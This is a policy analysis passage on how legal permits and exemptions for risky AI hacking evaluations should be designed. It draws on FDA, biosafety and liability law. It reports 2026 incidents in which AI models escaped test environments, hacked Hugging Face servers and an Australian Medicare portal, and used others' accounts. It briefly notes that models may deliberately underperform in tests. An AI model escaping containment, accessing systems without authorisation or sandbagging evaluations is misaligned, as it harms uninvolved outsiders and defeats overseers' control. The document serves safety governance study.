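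A recent example involves Britain's AI Security Institute. Since 2023, leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

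Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model and said only some American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model.

The published reasons came from one senior official, whom Politico did not name. The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also said the developers were American companies and the government followed this policy for every new frontier model. The White House did not reply when other journalists asked about it.

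The security argument makes some sense. If a new model can find weaknesses in American networks, their defenders would like to see it first. But the official did not explain how a test by an ally's safety institute would endanger those networks, or how long the American review would take. The other argument, that the companies are American, explains why the government thought it could ask, but not why British testing was a problem.

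On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither that article nor *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an official reason.

Butcher describes the original decision as an order, while Stan and Reuters call it a request. Given Anthropic's response, a request would have been enough, and it is much harder to challenge in court than an order. The institute also had no licence or letter that it could ask a judge to restore. Its access depended on the goodwill of the companies and, as it turned out, of a foreign government.

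The interruption was short, with about two and a half weeks between the first report and the reversal. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations, so the institute had missed the chance to test it before anyone used it. The institute is a well-funded government body and could give its staff other work. A university team that had hired three people to test one unreleased model would have been in serious trouble. Such a team can't estimate the withdrawal rate from one episode, but it has good reason not to assume the rate is close to zero.

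### Would researchers avoid embarrassing findings?

The calculation so far assumes that the withdrawal rate doesn't depend on what the team publishes. Suppose instead that one embarrassing paper would raise the rate from 0.10 to 0.25. The value of the facility's future research would fall from $6.67 million to $3.33 million, a loss almost as large as the cost of the building. Even without any threat, the team would have a reason not to publish the paper.

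Revocable permission would probably lead researchers to avoid some work, but rarely to falsify results. A team might choose a safer question or leave a suspicious pattern for someone else to investigate. Such avoidance is hard to measure because nobody can count studies that researchers never started. The closest evidence comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which cites informal reports that some testers choose milder attacks for fear of losing their accounts.

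The risk of losing permission depends largely on whether the findings would embarrass whoever granted it. A company that can close a research team's account has an interest in how its model performs. A regulator usually doesn't, and may welcome proof that a model is dangerous because it strengthens the case for regulation. But a regulator could be embarrassed by evidence that a model it had praised was unsafe, or that a containment plan it had approved didn't work. An administration that had promised light regulation might dislike almost any alarming result.

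American law gives researchers some protection against retaliation by officials. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may not deny someone a benefit because of their protected speech, even if they have no right to the benefit. A team that lost its letter a week after publishing a critical paper could invoke this rule, but it would have to show that the paper was the reason. The agency could still win by proving that it would have withdrawn the letter anyway. The rule doesn't bind private companies.

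Researchers also have reasons to publish bad news. Safety testers build their reputations by finding flaws, and a regulator that punished a well-known team would draw attention to the finding it wanted to suppress. These pressures probably protect famous researchers better than unknown ones, and they do little for a team that is still choosing its questions, because it has no finding to publish yet.

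### Why easily withdrawn permission may still be worth having

The university team should compare revocable permission with its alternative, which may be no permission at all. If the permission is too insecure to justify a $4 million facility, the team can choose not to build it and lose little beyond the cost of applying. It might still run a smaller study. If it could rent equipment for $500,000 a year and stop paying when permission ended, the same research would be profitable at any withdrawal rate.

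An agency may also grant permission because it can easily withdraw it. Officials, like researchers, can benefit from waiting to learn more before they commit. If they could never withdraw permission, they would want to know much more about the danger before granting it, which might take years in a new field. Being able to withdraw it lets them agree earlier and learn from the experiment. The same reasoning underlies the fear that agencies would write fewer no-action letters if courts made them hard to revoke.

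Revocable permission could benefit researchers if regulators grant it more readily than permanent permission. In a rough calculation with invented figures, the facility that becomes obsolete at a yearly rate of 0.10 would have a net value of $2.67 million with permanent permission and $1 million with permission withdrawn at a rate of 0.05. If a regulator would grant revocable permission to eight applicants in ten and permanent permission to only two, an applicant could expect $0.8 million from the revocable system and about $0.53 million from the permanent one. A high enough withdrawal rate would reverse this result, and nobody has measured how much more willing agencies are to grant relief that they can withdraw.

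The argument is convincing for short studies on ordinary equipment, such as a few months of red-teaming through a normal account. It is much weaker for the university team's plan, which needs a separate network and specialists who will want more than a few months' work. If permission were revoked partway through, the team would be left with a half-finished test environment that has almost no use, whereas the PredictIt academics could at least keep the data they had already collected.

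If revocable permission discourages investment, containment is the part of the plan most likely to suffer. Good isolation is expensive, must be in place before experiments begin and is hard to resell, so a team that doubts its permission will last has a financial reason to spend less on it. The team could rent shared computing instead, which is easier to abandon but may also be easier for a model to escape from. None of the four cases tested whether insecure permission makes researchers less careful in this way. If it does, the power to withdraw permission, which the authority keeps to protect the public, could make experiments more dangerous.

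## Does legal permission make the research safe for everyone else?

More secure permission might help the university team afford better containment, but the permission itself protects only the team. If an escaped model causes a hospital to lose its records, the team's letter from a regulator does not reduce the hospital's loss.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and, while looking for answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

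Hugging Face suffered the most serious intrusion. The models ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had also used other people's accounts on four services. None of these people or companies had agreed to take part in a hacking test.

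OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests sooner. In late May one of its teams saw a model exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, but OpenAI's technical report says on-call staff did not think it necessary to stop the evaluation. After an outage in early July, the company made repairs and resumed its tests on 7 July.

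The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI, which had caused the break-in, received an alert on 19 July, and the next day it connected the two events and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face therefore found the intrusion before OpenAI did, but learned its source only nine days after it began. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* argues that OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet, because Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the authorities by then.

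OpenAI led the main investigation, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike and oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee. It also invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to spend six days on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers only 26 June to 13 July. The models had begun misbehaving in May and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

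The three researchers wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the researchers had no access to the unreleased model behind most of the activity and received a much fuller set of data only near the end. Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all, but object that the company chose its investigators and decided what they saw. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

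Public authorities had a smaller role. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain safety incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

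OpenAI stopped the evaluation, locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some training of its newest models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes stricter isolation and a new requirement to automatically monitor its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In June, by contrast, staff let the evaluation continue after they knew what had set off the alarm. But OpenAI set the new rules itself and can relax them without anyone else's approval.

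### Did other incidents arise in testing?

Several other disclosed incidents happened during testing. Anthropic reported up to three on 30 July and Meta one on 6 August, according to Gravestein in *The Great Misalignment*. Both companies said their models had hacked real systems in tests before release, according to Axios. The incomplete visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October also came from a model under test.

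The Australian case is less clear. On 18 June an OpenAI model got into government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. OpenAI, rather than a customer, was therefore probably running the model, but the breach may have happened during training rather than a test.

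Notice took much longer than in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that officials read the email the following day, took four more days to tell the national cyber agency, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before writing, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

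OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case of its kind that the company has found among its models. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these cases, because companies don't publish the number of tests that end without trouble. But the cases do show that the legal risk to researchers is separate from the danger to outsiders. In-house staff have the least to fear from hacking law when they test their employer's models, yet their tests reached outsiders' computers.

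### Would a regulator's permission have changed the outcome?

OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission for the test. Hacking law allows a company to test its own models on computers it is entitled to use, and the federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary. OpenAI had no doubt that the test was legal, so a no-action letter would have changed nothing, and the models would still have escaped.

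Conditions attached to a permit might have helped. If a regulator had required OpenAI to stop any evaluation in which a model reached the internet without authorisation, and staff had followed that rule, they would have stopped the tests by 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A regulator could also have required monitoring. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. The company later ran the current version on the records and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

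Rules like these work only if the people who see a problem report it. The team that noticed the odd behaviour in May did not manage to make its importance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage. An outside supervisor would have heard nothing unless the permit had required that team to report directly to the supervisor.

Inspecting the test environment beforehand would probably not have prevented the escape. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the models got out through previously unknown flaws in supporting software. An inspector who visited in April would probably have approved the environment. OpenAI could then have pointed to that approval after the escape, and the inspector's agency would have had a reason to play down its own mistake.

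### How conditional exemptions could make research safer

Supporters of conditional exemptions point out that researchers will do some risky work whether or not the law is clear, and that those who fear prosecution or losing their accounts have a reason to keep quiet about it. *Safe Harbor* includes informal reports of testers who share sensitive findings only with close contacts, which is consistent with this argument. An exemption gives these researchers legal protection in return for describing their containment to a supervisor and reporting anything that goes wrong.

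Reporting could also help people outside the project. Models at both OpenAI and Anthropic were reaching outside systems without permission in May 2026, but the public didn't learn of either case until July or later. A supervisor who received prompt reports from both companies might have warned other laboratories, and perhaps the likely targets, before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the companies would have had to notice the activity first, and OpenAI took about two months to find the Medicare breach.

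Only people who need the exemption have a reason to accept the bargain. The university team might gladly submit to inspections in exchange for protection from prosecutors. OpenAI would gain almost nothing, because it can already run the same tests lawfully. A voluntary scheme could therefore supervise small teams but not the developers of the most capable models. To cover those developers, a legislature would have to require a permit for tests they can now legally run without one.

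### Why exemptions could make research more dangerous

The argument against exemptions is that researchers tend to take less care over containment when somebody else bears the cost of an accident, which economists call moral hazard.

The university team decides how much to spend on isolating its network, but outsiders would suffer most of the harm from an escape. If the team must compensate them, it has a financial reason to prevent that harm. An exemption that removes this duty gives the team a financial reason to buy only the protection it needs for itself. The team may also run more tests, because each one costs it less.

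Some invented figures illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose better isolation costs $300,000 and cuts the chance of a serious escape from 4% to 1%. An escape would cost outsiders $20 million and the team $2 million. The isolation is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of $660,000 (3% of $22 million). But the team's decision depends on how much of that loss it would have to pay.

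| The team's position | Expected saving to the team | Does isolation pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| It must compensate outsiders in full | $660,000 | Yes |
| An exemption removes the duty to compensate | $60,000 | No |
| It must compensate them but has only $5 million | $150,000 | No |
| It has full insurance, and the premium reflects the risk | $660,000 | Yes |

The third row shows a problem with relying on lawsuits alone. A team that can lose at most $5 million has no financial reason to prevent the rest of a $22 million loss. A university might have enough money to pay, but a three-person nonprofit would not. Insurance solves the problem only if the insurer can tell good isolation from bad, because otherwise the premium won't fall when the team improves its network.

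Most exemptions, including no-action letters, leave outsiders free to sue, so the moral-hazard argument is much weaker against them than against a statute that grants immunity from lawsuits. But fines also encourage care, so a team that no longer fears them may still spend a little less on precautions.

Another reply is that researchers have reasons besides the law to be careful. OpenAI's models broke into OpenAI's own systems as well, and the company delayed its research and the release of a new model. A university that let a model attack a hospital would struggle to recruit students or win another grant. But concern for reputation protects outsiders only if the public learns what happened, and in the Australian case that took about three months.

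The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit either side's argument well. OpenAI had no exemption, yet the prospect of lawsuits did not lead it to run its best monitoring on a test with reduced safeguards. Perhaps liability has little influence on engineers who don't expect an accident. Or perhaps the law on accidents caused by AI models was too uncertain to worry anyone, in which case clearer liability would do more good than an exemption.

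There is better evidence from medicine. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, studied the effects of an American rule that stops active-duty service members from suing over treatment in military hospitals. It found that patients who could not sue received about 5% less intensive treatment, with no measurable harm to their health. Immunity changed how doctors treated patients, but the care they left out seems to have been mostly unnecessary.

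Expecting the same of AI testing would be risky. Doctors meet their patients and answer to professional bodies if they neglect them, but a team testing a model will never meet most of the people it could hurt if it escaped, and AI testing has no established professional standard of care.

### What biosafety rules do differently

Laboratories that work with dangerous organisms face a similar problem, but their rules tie permission to containment much more closely than a no-action letter does. The NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering, as revised in 2024, set four levels of containment, and experiments on more dangerous organisms normally need a higher level. Scientists work on an open bench at the lowest level, and in sealed cabinets or pressurised suits at the highest, where the laboratory also filters the air leaving it.

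Riskier experiments also need more approval. Scientists may begin some low-risk experiments as soon as they notify their institution's biosafety committee, but riskier ones need the committee's approval first, and a few also need approval from the NIH. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other connection to the institution. An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must apply the guidelines to all its genetic engineering work, including work funded by others.

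In Britain, the law rather than a funding condition requires laboratories that work with genetically modified microorganisms to assess the risk and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. They cannot begin work in the two most dangerous classes until the regulator consents.

A similar system for the university team would start with how capable the model was and how well the network could contain it, whereas an agency considering a no-action letter mainly asks which law the plan might break. Someone with no stake in the results would also have a say. If the team switched to a more capable model, it would have to improve its containment before continuing.

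Biosafety permission has not always prevented accidents. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site of government-licensed laboratories at Pirbright in southern England and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains. People at the site had raised concerns about the drains years earlier. The department that issued the licence was also a major customer of the site's research institute. A later review recommended giving the job to a more independent regulator.

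The comparison between biosafety and software fails in several ways. A biosafety committee usually knows roughly what an organism can do before it chooses a containment level, but a team starting a dangerous-capability evaluation has to choose containment before it knows what the model can do. The team could base containment on the previous model's capabilities and add a safety margin, but nobody knows how large that margin should be.

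Unlike a virus, a model with hacking skills may also search for weaknesses in the laboratory, and several copies can share what they find. An environment that held one model may not hold the next, even if nobody has changed it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent more escapes. OpenAI said in November that the July incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

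Software also has some advantages. Computers can record nearly everything a model does, and staff can stop a test in seconds if they know something is wrong. OpenAI shut down the models involved within days, which no one could do with an escaped virus. A fair comparison would put less weight on containment and more on monitoring and whether someone has the authority to stop the test.

The system of local committees would be harder to copy. Biosafety committees can learn from decades of accidents and draw on a large profession of safety officers, while few universities employ anyone who could judge whether a network is secure enough to contain a frontier model. The American approach also relies heavily on the threat of withdrawing federal research grants. That threat would not affect AI companies, which run most tests of unreleased models with their own money.

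### The bills on shutdown and liability

American legislators responded to the summer's incidents with proposals that would apply to developers with or without an exemption. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

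Congress had not passed the bill by late November. Lieu, by then the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted a vote before the new Congress meets in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass by then, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, and President Trump has threatened to veto their legislation, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

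A shutdown power would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could already stop its evaluation, but on-call staff thought in June that they didn't need to, and in July the company learned of the break-in only after it had ended. Homeland Security could not have ordered a shutdown in time either, because nobody had told it which company's models were responsible. The bill would be more useful against a model that kept attacking after its developer had identified it, or a developer that refused to act.

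Senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they argue liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Congress does not appear to have passed any such law by early December.

The details of the law would matter a great deal to the university team. The senators spoke of liability for misuse, which describes a criminal using a model to rob a bank better than it describes a test that goes wrong. If the law also covered accidents, a team testing somebody else's model would presumably count as a user and face liability alongside the developer. Criminal penalties would also make researchers want an exemption more. Congress could address this by protecting careful testers from prosecution while still requiring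 them to pay for the harm they cause.

### Should an exemption waive compensation?

An exemption should not remove an outsider's right to compensation. A regulator can reasonably give up its own power to fine a research team, since it represents the public that benefits from the research. It has a much weaker claim to give up money that the team owes to a hospital harmed by the experiment. The hospital did not choose the experiment, and if it absorbs the loss, it is in effect paying for the research. The EU's AI sandboxes already leave participants liable to third parties.

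The main objection to full liability is that it could drive out small teams, whose work may prevent much larger accidents later. That is a good reason to help them pay for insurance, or to have the public share the cost of a very large accident, but someone should still compensate anyone who is harmed. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 takes this approach to nuclear power. It limits what American operators owe after an accident, but requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund.

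Keeping the right to sue may not be enough, because outsiders can find it hard to win. After the Pirbright leak, farmers whose animals stayed healthy lost money because the government restricted livestock movements. In 2009 an English court rejected their claims against the site's operators, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. Many victims of a hacking accident would face the same difficulty, since they might lose a week's business without any damage to their property. A company in Hugging Face's position could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it would have to meet the Act's intent requirement.

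Victims may therefore have to rely on negotiation. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that in July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. Delangue could ask OpenAI's executives in person and had the whole industry's attention. A small clinic with a broken booking system would have much less bargaining power. To protect it, a legislature would need to let it sue without having to prove intent or negligence.

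## How should an exemption for risky AI safety research be designed?

A well-designed exemption would let the university team plan its work without leaving a clinic to pay for the team's accidents. American drug regulators have pursued a similar aim for decades by letting companies and universities give unapproved drugs to volunteers.

### A working model: trials of unapproved drugs

A company generally can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the FDA won't approve it until somebody has tested it on people. Part 312 of title 21 of the federal regulations provides an exemption that allows this testing. Anyone who wants to run a trial sends the FDA an investigational new drug application describing the drug, the evidence so far, the trial plan and the researchers. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a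 clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend the trial. The applicant therefore doesn't need a reply from the FDA to begin, whereas an applicant for a CFTC no-action letter has no relief if the agency doesn't respond.

The FDA can put an early drug trial on hold only for specified reasons. Under eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the main ones are an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified researchers, misleading information about the drug, and too little information to judge the risk. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the agency must first try to settle the matter with whoever is running the trial. It can then order a hold by telephone, with a brief explanation. Ending the exemption takes longer, because the FDA must propose it in writing, consider the reply and offer a hearing. The agency can skip those steps if the trial is an immediate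 and substantial danger to health, but it must offer a hearing afterwards on whether to reinstate the exemption.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The trial may start if the FDA has not objected | 30 days after the FDA receives the application |
| The FDA explains a hold in writing | Within 30 days of imposing it |
| The FDA answers a complete response to the hold | Within 30 days |
| The applicant answers a proposal to end the exemption | Within 30 days |
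| The applicant asks for a hearing if the FDA rejects that answer | Within 10 days |
| The FDA may declare an application inactive | After all its trials have been on hold for a year |

Most drug trials start on time. In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 (8.9%) on hold in the first 30 days. More than half of the applications put on hold became active within a year. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports 380 holds at the centre in fiscal 2022, up from 234 in 2018. These later totals probably include trials already under way, so we can't compare them directly with the 2013 figure.

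Holds can last many months. Clinical Leader (2024) describes a study of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies between 2020 and 2022. The FDA had lifted about 80% of them after an average of 6.2 months, though some lasted more than 19 months. The average excludes holds still in force, so the typical wait was probably longer. A six-month hold would take up a quarter of the university team's two-year study.

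The threat of a hold also affects trials that never receive one. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says that applicants who fear holds send more data than the agency needs, and that one advisory meeting is rarely enough for a complex product. First trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China, though much of the delay comes from hospital contracts, ethics review and recruitment. In September FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which research institutions help applicants prepare, and the agency reviews each part of an application as it arrives.

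AI regulators could copy the FDA's procedure more easily than its judgement of risk. Drug reviewers usually have animal studies to consult, and the people most at risk in a drug trial have agreed to take part, whereas tests of an AI model's hacking skills put strangers most at risk. The FDA can also require an application because running a trial without one is illegal, but developers can run those tests on their own models without asking anybody.

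### A legal basis and the people it binds

A staff letter is easy to lose and hard to defend in court. Congress could solve both problems with a statute that made the permit a decision of the agency itself and let any federal court review it. The statute could also bind prosecutors, which a regulator's staff can't do. Legislation is slow to pass and can become outdated quickly, but drug law reduces the risk of becoming outdated by leaving the details to FDA regulations. An AI statute could do the same by setting the researchers' protections and leaving technical standards to an agency. For a few months of low-risk work, a staff letter would be quicker and probably good enough.

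A permit should list the laws it covers. Otherwise, a research team could satisfy one regulator and still be prosecuted by a state. The authorities that enforce those laws will object if another agency limits their powers, and they may recognize a danger the permitting agency has missed. They should therefore have a month to raise objections, even though this slows every application.

Private claims need separate treatment. A permit should stop the developer from suing over tests that follow the agreed terms, but a third party, such as a hospital, should still be able to claim for damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that complying with a federal regime should not in itself create immunity or a safe harbor. This is a good argument against protecting a careless team from its victims' claims, but a weaker one against a permit that only removes penalties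 for the tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar middle position, calling for safe harbors for good-faith research that depend on good practice and leave no gap in liability.

### How permission should end

A permit should last for a fixed term, long enough to finish the study, because a team can't plan around permission that may end any day. The drawback is that a mistaken approval would stay in force longer. AI can also change a lot in two years, so the permit should limit how capable the models can be. A team that applies for renewal on time should keep its permit until the agency decides, as licence holders already do under section 558(c).

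During the term, the agency should be able to withdraw the permit only on listed grounds, such as false information, an uncorrected breach of the terms or containment that is no longer adequate. The list should explicitly exclude the discovery of a dangerous capability. Because nobody can list every danger in advance, the agency's head should also be able to act on an unlisted danger to outsiders, but only in writing and with evidence. This power would be narrower than the one in the FDA's rules, which let the FDA's head stop some less rigorous studies in the public interest.

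Requiring agencies to give written reasons and 30 days to correct a problem would prevent a repeat of the PredictIt withdrawal. It would also take up staff time, and agencies might issue fewer permits as a result. The FDA explains its holds, but it is a large agency that charges drug companies substantial fees. A new AI office would need an adequate budget before it could promise the same.

Thirty days is too long if a model is attacking a hospital, so the agency also needs an emergency suspension power. The FRONTIER Act contains a useful draft of one. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that two representatives introduced the bill in July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. It would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a frontier model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for 90 days on a full finding, renewable only on a new one. According to the Office of Congresswoman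 Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order.

But the bill's threshold is too high for research permits. The Secretary could act only against an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports the same figures for deaths and damage in Anthropic's proposal. This threshold may be sensible for shutting down a company's main product. Pausing one experiment is much less disruptive, so the agency should be able to do it as soon as a model reaches an outsider's computer.

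If a suspension has a time limit, it could expire before investigators understand what went wrong, and a dangerous test could resume. The FDA avoids this by keeping a hold in force until it lifts the hold itself, even if it misses its own deadline, so researchers have to wait when the FDA is slow. A compromise would be to let the general suspension expire but keep the equipment involved in the breach switched off until the agency accepts the repair. If the agency didn't answer a complete repair report within 30 days, the team could ask a court to decide.

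If a permit ends for any reason other than danger, the team should have about six months to finish experiments already under way, preserve its data and safely destroy its attack tools. This notice period also makes investment easier to justify, as calculated earlier. The democratic objection is that a newly elected government would have to tolerate research it opposes during those months, though it could stop issuing new permits immediately and Congress could repeal the scheme.

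### Protecting people outside the project

Containment should depend on the model's abilities and the tools it receives, but the team won't know those abilities until it tests the model. Drug researchers face a similar problem and usually start with 20 to 80 people before moving to hundreds. A hacking study could start with a few tools on a completely closed network and add more only if containment holds. Strict containment may cost more than a small team can afford, so the government might have to pay for shared facilities.

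The team should report any loss of control to the agency and to the affected outsiders within 24 hours. OpenAI's delays in 2026 are the obvious reason for this rule. Short deadlines will produce false alarms, and a team may stay quiet if its report could be used to punish it. A team that reports promptly should therefore be exempt from fines unless it was reckless, but it should still pay any compensation it owes. One agency should collect the reports, since *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes current efforts to catalogue AI flaws and incidents as fragmented.

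Insurance would ensure that a small team could pay for the harm it caused, but it might be expensive or unavailable. Insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to answer quickly either way. If no insurer will cover hacking tests, the state could run a fund and charge permit holders according to their precautions. Taxpayers might then subsidise dangerous work.

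### New models, outside researchers and bad news

A research permit could cover any model below a stated level of hacking ability, to avoid the delays that made Upstart give up its no-action letter. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because an AI system can change within days. It would be better for a permit to separate the legal protection from the safety finding. A team that switched to a new model would keep its legal protection, but could not run that model until it had checked the containment again. This approach relies on measuring ability correctly, and some models may deliberately underperform in tests, so the stated level needs a generous margin.

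A permit is of little use if the developer won't provide the model, and Stanford HAI found that companies' policies on independent evaluation were inconsistent and opaque. Under the drug rules, a researcher who wants to study another company's drug can, with that company's permission, refer the FDA to technical information the company has already filed. An AI developer could similarly file a confidential description of its model once, and several independent teams could rely on it without seeing it.

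Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving outside evaluators much deeper access, like an employee's, while they work inside a developer. The developer could refuse a request only if it gave the evaluators a specific reason. Companies will object that this exposes their most valuable secrets. Supervised work on company-managed computers would reduce that risk but take up the developer's staff time. A statute could go a little further and let the agency review a developer's refusal to give a permit holder access.

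Researchers also need protection when their findings embarrass the agency or the developer. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive details, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Criminals could learn an attack from a paper, so the developer should have time to fix a flaw before the team publishes the details. If the agency moves to withdraw a permit within six months of a critical paper, it should have to prove that it would have done so anyway.

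### A permit for a hacking evaluation

The outline below assumes that Congress has authorised such permits and chosen an agency with technical staff to issue them. One candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that works with developers on testing. The Institute for Law and AI reports that a draft bill would give CAISI $100 million a year and a larger, quasi-regulatory role. The numbers in the permit are suggestions.

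| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Work covered | Named staff may test whether AI models can break into servers the university owns |
| Legal effect | No prosecution or fines under listed federal and state hacking laws for permitted tests; no claim by the developer over tests within the agreed terms; outsiders keep their claims |
| Start | 30 days after a complete application, unless the agency objects in writing on a listed ground |
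| Term | Two years; a timely renewal request keeps the permit in force |
| Models | Any model below an agreed score on a hacking test; the team gives five working days' notice of each new one and checks the containment again |
| Containment | A separate network with no internet connection; an outside firm attacks it before the first test; someone with authority to stop the test is always on duty |
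| Automatic stop | The team stops after any unexplained outside connection and does not restart until it finds the cause |
| Incidents | The team tells the agency and affected outsiders within 24 hours; a prompt report prevents fines unless the team was reckless |
| Compensation | $25 million of insurance; outsiders need not prove negligence |
| Emergency suspension | Immediate; written reasons within three working days; lapses after 14 days unless the agency's head extends it on fresh evidence, to at most 45 days in total |
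| After a breach | Affected equipment stays off until the agency accepts the repair; the agency answers a complete repair report within 30 days |
| Withdrawal | Listed grounds only, with written reasons, 30 days to correct the problem, a hearing and court review |
| Wind-down | Six months, unless the work is dangerous |
| Findings | The team decides what to publish, but withholds attack details for 90 days so the developer can fix the flaw |

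**A breach of containment.** In the ninth month, at 2 a.m., a model finds a flaw in the software that manages the test servers. It escapes through an unnoticed maintenance connection and enters a clinic's booking system. A monitor raises the alarm, and the person on duty stops the test 20 minutes later.

The team has until 2 a.m. on Wednesday to tell the agency and the clinic. The agency telephones on Tuesday afternoon to suspend all testing, and sends its reasons by Friday with the network records attached. Before the team can restart, it must remove the connection, check that no copy of the model is running elsewhere and have an outside firm confirm the repair. Meanwhile, its staff can analyse results they already have.

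Suppose the team submits its repair report on day 12. The agency's head extends the general suspension because the records suggest a second flaw, then lets it lapse on day 30 after engineers rule out that flaw. Tests resume on a separate set of servers, but the affected servers stay off until the agency accepts the repair. The clinic claims its lost income from the insurer. If the person on duty had ignored the alarm, the team could have lost its protection from fines, and the agency would have had grounds to propose withdrawing the exemption.

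The permit would be much less effective if the monitor missed the escape, because the team could not report what it didn't know about, and the clinic might be the first to notice. The agency would also need someone on call who could read network records, which is harder to arrange than a telephone number.

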